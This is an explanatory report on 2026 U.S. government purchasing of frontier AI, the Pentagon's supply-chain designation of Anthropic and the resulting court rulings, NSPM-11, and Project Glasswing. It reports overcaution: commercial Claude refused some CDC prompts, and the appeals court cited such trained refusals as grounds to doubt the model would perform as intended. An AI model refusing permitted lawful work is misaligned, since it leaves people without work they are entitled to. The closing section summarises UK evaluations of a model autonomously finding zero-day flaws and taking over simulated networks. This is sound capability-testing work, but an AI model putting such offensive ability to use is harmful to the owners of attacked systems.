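# The competition to obtain frontier AI and its effects on government purchasing and security policy

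## How governments and companies obtain frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States, make these models. Their customers include federal agencies, foreign governments, banks and software firms. In 2026, these customers competed to get new models soon after they were developed, in some cases before their public release.

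In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, to selected organisations but not to the public. By 10 June the intelligence agencies had access, but several federal chief information officers, who run their agencies' computer systems, were complaining that private companies had the model and they did not. Many of them "are arbitrarily blocked", one person told the news site Nextgov/FCW, according to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. The article reports no complaints about price. The officials wanted permission from the White House, or at least instructions.

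### What a buyer obtains

A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and most buyers never receive them. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can refuse a customer at the start or switch the model off later. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government restricted foreign access to them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the frustration among companies that had no part in the dispute and no copy of the model to fall back on.

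Many companies buy through a cloud reseller instead. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced Fable 5 in June, it offered the model through two services. With Amazon Bedrock, the customer's data stays within Amazon's infrastructure. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and Amazon handles the login and billing. Customers of both services are still subject to Anthropic's restrictions. Mythos 5, the same model without Fable 5's safety filters, went only to a small group that already had Mythos Preview. When AWS (2026) announced the successor, Fable 5.1, in September, it noted that Anthropic's extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the model is offered.

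AI models used for secret work must run on classified networks, and either the government or the company can refuse such an arrangement. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explained that the approval covers Impact Level 6 networks, which carry secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, a not-quite-official label for systems with the highest classification. Anthropic was not among the companies, although its Claude model already ran on classified networks inside a toolkit from the software company Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was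 paying.

Downloadable weights give the buyer the most control. Anyone with enough chips and staff can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot remotely shut it off. Michael called open-source models a new effort for his department. The obstacle here is more likely to be the buyer's own rules. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies objecting to a draft federal contract clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Buyers also cannot obtain a model like Mythos this way. Anthropic held it back for fear of its hacking ability, and publishing the weights would give that ability to everyone.

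### The four steps to a federal employee's use

A developer first decides whether to release a model to everybody, to selected organisations or to nobody. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that more than 40 companies and organisations were in the first group to get Mythos Preview. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, leaves this decision with the developer. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. Export law is a separate power, and it affected Anthropic's customers ten days after the order was signed.

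The next step is security approval, which for cloud services in civilian agencies usually means FedRAMP, the government's common security authorisation. The approval applies to a service, so a new model can reach agencies through a service that already has it. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August 2026 through the FedRAMP-authorised ChatGPT Enterprise. The Pentagon has its own authorisations to operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed them among the "blockers" to eliminate in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute.

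The agency then needs a contract or a similar agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that some agencies awarded new contracts to get AI, while in other cases industry brought a capability to an agency that had set no requirement for it. Some agencies used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations to develop more advanced systems. Some bought software as a product and others bought a continuing service, which suits frontier models better because the supplier can replace one version with the next.

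Last, the agency has to let its staff use the model. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) obtained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June and still had no clear White House guidance a week later. The steps need not come in this order. One person who spoke about the blocked technology chiefs described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, which would stop an agency before it had anything to approve or sign.

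Five parts of the government have a hand in these steps:

- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the government as a whole, and in October 2026 it issued an AI policy for new contracts, which Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described and which took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.
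- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies what their contracts must contain; the law firm McCarter & English (2026) summarised its memo M-26-04, under which agencies had to put "Unbiased AI Principles" into language-model contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides under the June order which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", and a senior official there wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.
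- CISA defends civilian government networks, issues directives that agencies must follow, and under the same order helps agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get suitable security tools, including covered models.
- The Commerce Department controls exports, and its permission brought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back in July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*; its standards institute, NIST, also advises on model testing.

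### Why buyers hurry

Civilian agencies mostly describe defensive uses for frontier models. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and the Treasury Department sought Mythos to find flaws in its own software, the Miami Herald reported, citing Bloomberg. According to CyberScoop, Mythos appeals to understaffed network defenders because it might let them sort flaws faster, and find deeper ones, before an adversary does.

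The military argument for frontier AI is that the United States is in a race with its adversaries. "Speed wins", Hegseth wrote in the January strategy. He referred only to "adversaries", but GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* connected the strategy with China's military buildup. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, interpret the administration's whole approach to federal AI as a pursuit of dominance, "particularly against China". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump set the goal of a lasting advantage over "any and all adversaries".

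Another complaint is that government staff work with older AI tools than the public has. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered his AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline does not apply to models that have not been publicly released, such as Mythos Preview. Trump's June memorandum calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and does not tie this to public release. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported a growing view in the White House that the agencies were too slow. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gives "to meet surging demand"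 as the purpose of faster adoption. This is direct evidence that officials saw demand and acted on it, though they were also describing a policy they wanted to promote.

Saving labour is more prominent in sales material than in the security documents. AWS advertised Fable 5 as able to work for long periods without intervention on tasks in finance, law and engineering. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to build AI agents for office work, and he wanted three million civilian and military staff to have AI, but he did not promise any specific saving.

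Pentagon officials also fear falling behind rivals within the department. Under the strategy, the AI office ranks projects every month by speed and impact, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. These rules give commanders a reason to adopt AI quickly, whatever China does.

### What haste costs, according to critics

Hegseth acknowledged one drawback when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy dropped "responsible AI" as a special, higher standard, so military uses of AI need only meet the legal test that applies to force in general.

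Privacy advocates and other critics raised related objections to the June memorandum, mostly warnings about what may happen. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, thought promised protections for children and communities would likely give way to faster deployment.

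Dependence on suppliers is better documented. In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the United States is buying a technology it "cannot easily walk away from". DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the NSA lost access to the model that same month, during a dispute between the government and Anthropic. The June memorandum partly addresses this dependence by directing agencies to bring in models from several vendors and prohibiting vendors from disabling systems that the military relies on.

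GAO based its criticisms on interviews with procurement officials. Some struggled to find technical experts who could judge contractors' proposals, and some found the costs of AI hard to understand. The agencies did not regularly collect or share what they had learned, so each risked repeating the others' mistakes. Buying quickly makes these problems worse, and agencies still have work to do after a purchase. One person who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for the Defense One article called Mythos "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check every flaw it reported and decide what to do about it.

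### Federal spending on AI

The best-known figures on federal AI contracts come from Gregory Dawson, James Denford, Kevin Desouza and their co-authors, who have counted the contracts since 2022. The latest count is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Morrow, 2026), a Brookings publication dated 18 May. They take contract records from the data firm Leadership Connect and keep those with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They then record obligated money, which is what the government has committed so far, and potential value, which is the most a contract could be worth. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, treat obligated money as a sign of current investment and potential value as a sign of future appetite.

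| | Five years to August 2022 | Year to August 2023 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Obligated money | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Pentagon's share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |

*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, emphasises that obligated money grew by 966% and potential value by 1,912% between the last two columns. (Denford and colleagues later gave the starting point for obligated money as $355 million, but the 966% figure is correct only if the starting point was $675 million.) However, the earlier column covers 12 months and the later one covers 31. Growth per month was smaller but still fast. Obligated money grew about fourfold, potential value about eightfold,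 and the number of contracts by less than half.

Potential value is a weaker measure than obligated money. In the year to August 2023, 226 contracts had a ceiling of $15 million and another 25 had a ceiling of $30 million. Together they made up about nine tenths of that year's potential value, but agencies had not yet obligated any money to them. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set the ceilings at the highest amount they could sign for. In the latest period, obligated money is about 8% of potential value.

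Dawson and colleagues credit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with accelerating the spending, but more than half of the 31 months had passed before Trump took office in January 2025, so the totals are not enough to establish whether it did. The totals are also a poor measure of spending on frontier models. The largest vendors by value are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which are contractors and integrators rather than frontier developers. A search for "AI" in contract descriptions also misses any model that comes as part of a broader software deal. Other methods produce quite different estimates. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market-research analysis, put AI obligations at $5.6 billion for those three fiscal years, with growth of only 6%.

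## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI. By March 2026 it had declared Anthropic a danger to national security and ordered Claude removed from all its systems. The two sides had disagreed about whether Anthropic could forbid two military uses of its models. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's response.

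### Fast fielding and "any lawful use"

The 30-day deadline for fielding new models was one of several in Hegseth's January strategy. The Department of War memo also set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and an aggressive timeline. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, major parts of the Pentagon had 30 days to propose at least three projects of their own. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, lists a 90-day deadline for benchmarks of model objectivity.

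Defense One reported that every Pentagon contract for AI services had to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which put the deadline at 8 July. This language lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying in a speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that Hegseth also announced plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on classified and unclassified networks.

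The Pentagon had made this demand of Anthropic before the January strategy. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. When the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a new platform, in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". So the Pentagon's wish to have Claude on the platform led directly to the demand, which the strategy extended to every AI supplier.

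### The two limits Anthropic kept

Before the dispute, the relationship had gone well. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

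In the GenAI.mil talks, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, between December and March. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Improvements in the models could resolve the first objection but not the second, because more capable models make mass surveillance easier.

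Michael objected most to how exceptions would work. In a memo of 2 March 2026, he wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

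Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to avoid some tasks, running safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and the monitoring in Claude Gov could not intervene. The effects of training, however, stay in the model regardless of the contract's terms, so a model supplied for "any lawful use" may still refuse a lawful request. This became important in the appeals court.

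### From ultimatum to designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a hazard and the second that it was indispensable.

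Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon Trump posted an order to every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that, as worded, covered work unrelated to defence.

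Michael's four-page justification, dated 2 March, and Hegseth's formal determination, dated 3 March, came afterwards. Anthropic received a letter about the determination on 4 March but, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026), did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

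Civilian agencies complied with Trump's post within days, though they had no dispute with Anthropic. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled or suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before most of those losses could occur.

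OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI. By May, the Pentagon had eight approved suppliers for its classified networks, including OpenAI, and under the January strategy their contracts would also have to include "any lawful use" language. Hegseth had been right that other vendors were available. However, the Pentagon needed to replace Claude only because it had excluded Claude, so these deals are poor evidence of rising demand for AI.

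### Two laws against supply-chain risks

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Both require the official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but they differ in ways that affected the outcome.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
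| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Covered information technology, without that limit |
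| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To win, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The two sides argued mostly about motive, and Lin took much of her evidence from the government's statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

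The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. This is hard to settle from the timing, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, while Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier depended only on whether Anthropic accepted the terms. Lin pointed out that nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations were in the news, although the restrictions were two years old. She also cited the government's own filing, in which its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". This implied that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the penalties. The breadth of the penalties seems to be stronger evidence than either of Lin's points, because a disagreement about military contracts does not explain a ban that reached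 the federal housing finance regulator.

Lin's second ground was due process, because the government barred Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond. She thought a response would have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company can neither alter it nor shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. In court the government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that a future model might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that this is true of any "black box" AI model.

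Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure, though Hegseth had asserted that none was available. The government admitted that no statute authorized the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

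The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was already on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The appeals court ruling

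The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April its three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. MeriTalk explained that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, regardless of Lin's ruling on the other designation.

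At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her argument on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused more on the model's opacity. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested setting aside the heated rhetoric and the idea of a remote kill switch, because the concern that the model "is unpredictable" would remain.

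Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk under the statute. They reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. In their view, the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

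Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and thought them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin wanted some reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and these incidents supply none. Katsas and Rao thought it was enough that the Pentagon could not predict how Claude would behave.

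The wording of the statutes partly explains this difference. Section 4713 applies to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The government made a similar argument to the appeals court in September, after Lin's ruling, calling the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

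The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. The 2018 act lets an agency head delay notice when a national security interest is urgent, but Lin had found no urgency that could excuse acting before giving notice. The appeals court did not have to rule on Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the measures that most resembled punishment.

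Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet it, but that would support the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".) At the May hearing she had spoken of a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) made the related criticism that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

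On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a prediction.

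As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's dealings with civilian agencies and its commercial business with defence contractors. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer industry's trade association, CCIA, called the D.C. Circuit's ruling troubling because more kinds of conduct could now make a supplier a "supply chain risk".

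### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Fifteen outside briefs in the appeals court supported Anthropic. They came from groups as different as retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one brief supported the Pentagon. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote it, and he has made the Pentagon's case better than Michael did in his memo.

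Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know beforehand that they can use it. If the terms are vague, they may have to stop and ask a company that voters cannot remove what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon. Anthropic's proposal for exceptions by telephone makes this worry concrete. A supplier with two limits could also add a third once the military depends on it.

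This is a good argument for not buying Claude, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could make that choice. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its systems to another vendor. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals court that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude without issuing a declaration that damages the company's reputation. The government's best reply is that ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from other contractors' products, such as the Palantir toolkit. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can exclude subcontractors too, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo.

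Anthropic's case is strongest on weapons. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, and may reasonably refuse to supply the product for a use in which failure kills people. The Pentagon tests the models itself, but a few weeks of tests may not reveal a rare error. On surveillance, Anthropic was judging gaps in the law, which is normally the job of Congress and the courts. Amodei would reply that the law has not caught up, and that a company need not take part in everything that is still legal.

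Excluding Anthropic also deprived the government of a leading supplier. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's abilities, and within weeks of the designation the NSA and other agencies were seeking or using Mythos. The rest of the government evidently did not think Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, between the appeals court hearing and the two rulings, Trump signed NSPM-11, which made much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. In the text, the White House blames previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI. NSPM-11 replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject.

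The memorandum calls for new models "without delay" and from several vendors. It also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Michael had described similar dangers in his memo about Anthropic.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's limits would break this rule. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use." Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or modify a deployed model and that its usage policy gave it no technical control. An agency might argue that refusals trained into a model "prevent use" of it. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a strict reading would exclude most of the suppliers the memorandum is meant to attract.

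Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days for most of the work:

| Due date | Main tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 3 September 2026 | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons; issue a policy on AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan for enough computing power |
| 3 October 2026 | Revise procurement so that agencies can quickly take on the best models from several vendors; form partnerships with AI companies to protect their models from theft; write a joint strategy for AI security; submit standard methods for testing models |

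The procurement revision is meant to close the "capability gap" with the public that Hegseth complained of in January. The directive on autonomous weapons matters to the dispute with Anthropic because, if a contract permits any lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy still limit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI.

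Under section 3, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The penalty is broader than a supply-chain designation in one respect, because officials do not have to find any risk of sabotage or manipulation.

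The memorandum names no company, but Breaking Defense interpreted it as a message to the industry that the government wanted everyone except Anthropic. Its resemblance to Michael's memo supports that reading, as does its timing, three months after the designation and with both court cases undecided.

An agency head may waive the termination rule to keep a supplier for up to a year where national security requires it, for example for testing, sharing threat intelligence or "mission-critical applications". The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense pointed out that a waiver would let the NSA keep using Mythos. Trump did not specify whether an agency could renew a waiver after a year.

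## Project Glasswing and the companies seeking a place in it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By the end of April, Anthropic had proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, and the White House had objected.

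### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes AI that can surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's developers did not know about. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and in many cases worked out how an attacker could use them.

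The same skill helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic expected other developers to have it soon, perhaps including some who would be careless with it, and wanted defenders to have a head start. A general release would need safeguards that stop attackers without stopping professional security testers, who often make similar requests. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards.

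Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and an AFP story in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, mentioned accusations that Anthropic was overhyping a technology on which its business depends. There was little early public evidence of Anthropic's discoveries. In mid-April VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, searched CVEs, the entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws, and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. But a week was too short a time to judge by, because people who find flaws customarily wait up to 90 days before publishing them so that developers can prepare a fix.

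### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Better early evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. It had access to Mythos Preview before the launch and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The institute first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

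These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also used simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office network before reaching those systems.

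The ranges were easier than many real targets. The institute gave the model a foothold inside a network that nobody was defending, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. It could not say whether well-defended networks were also at risk.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results of its May tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. The size of the gap is uncertain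 because only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

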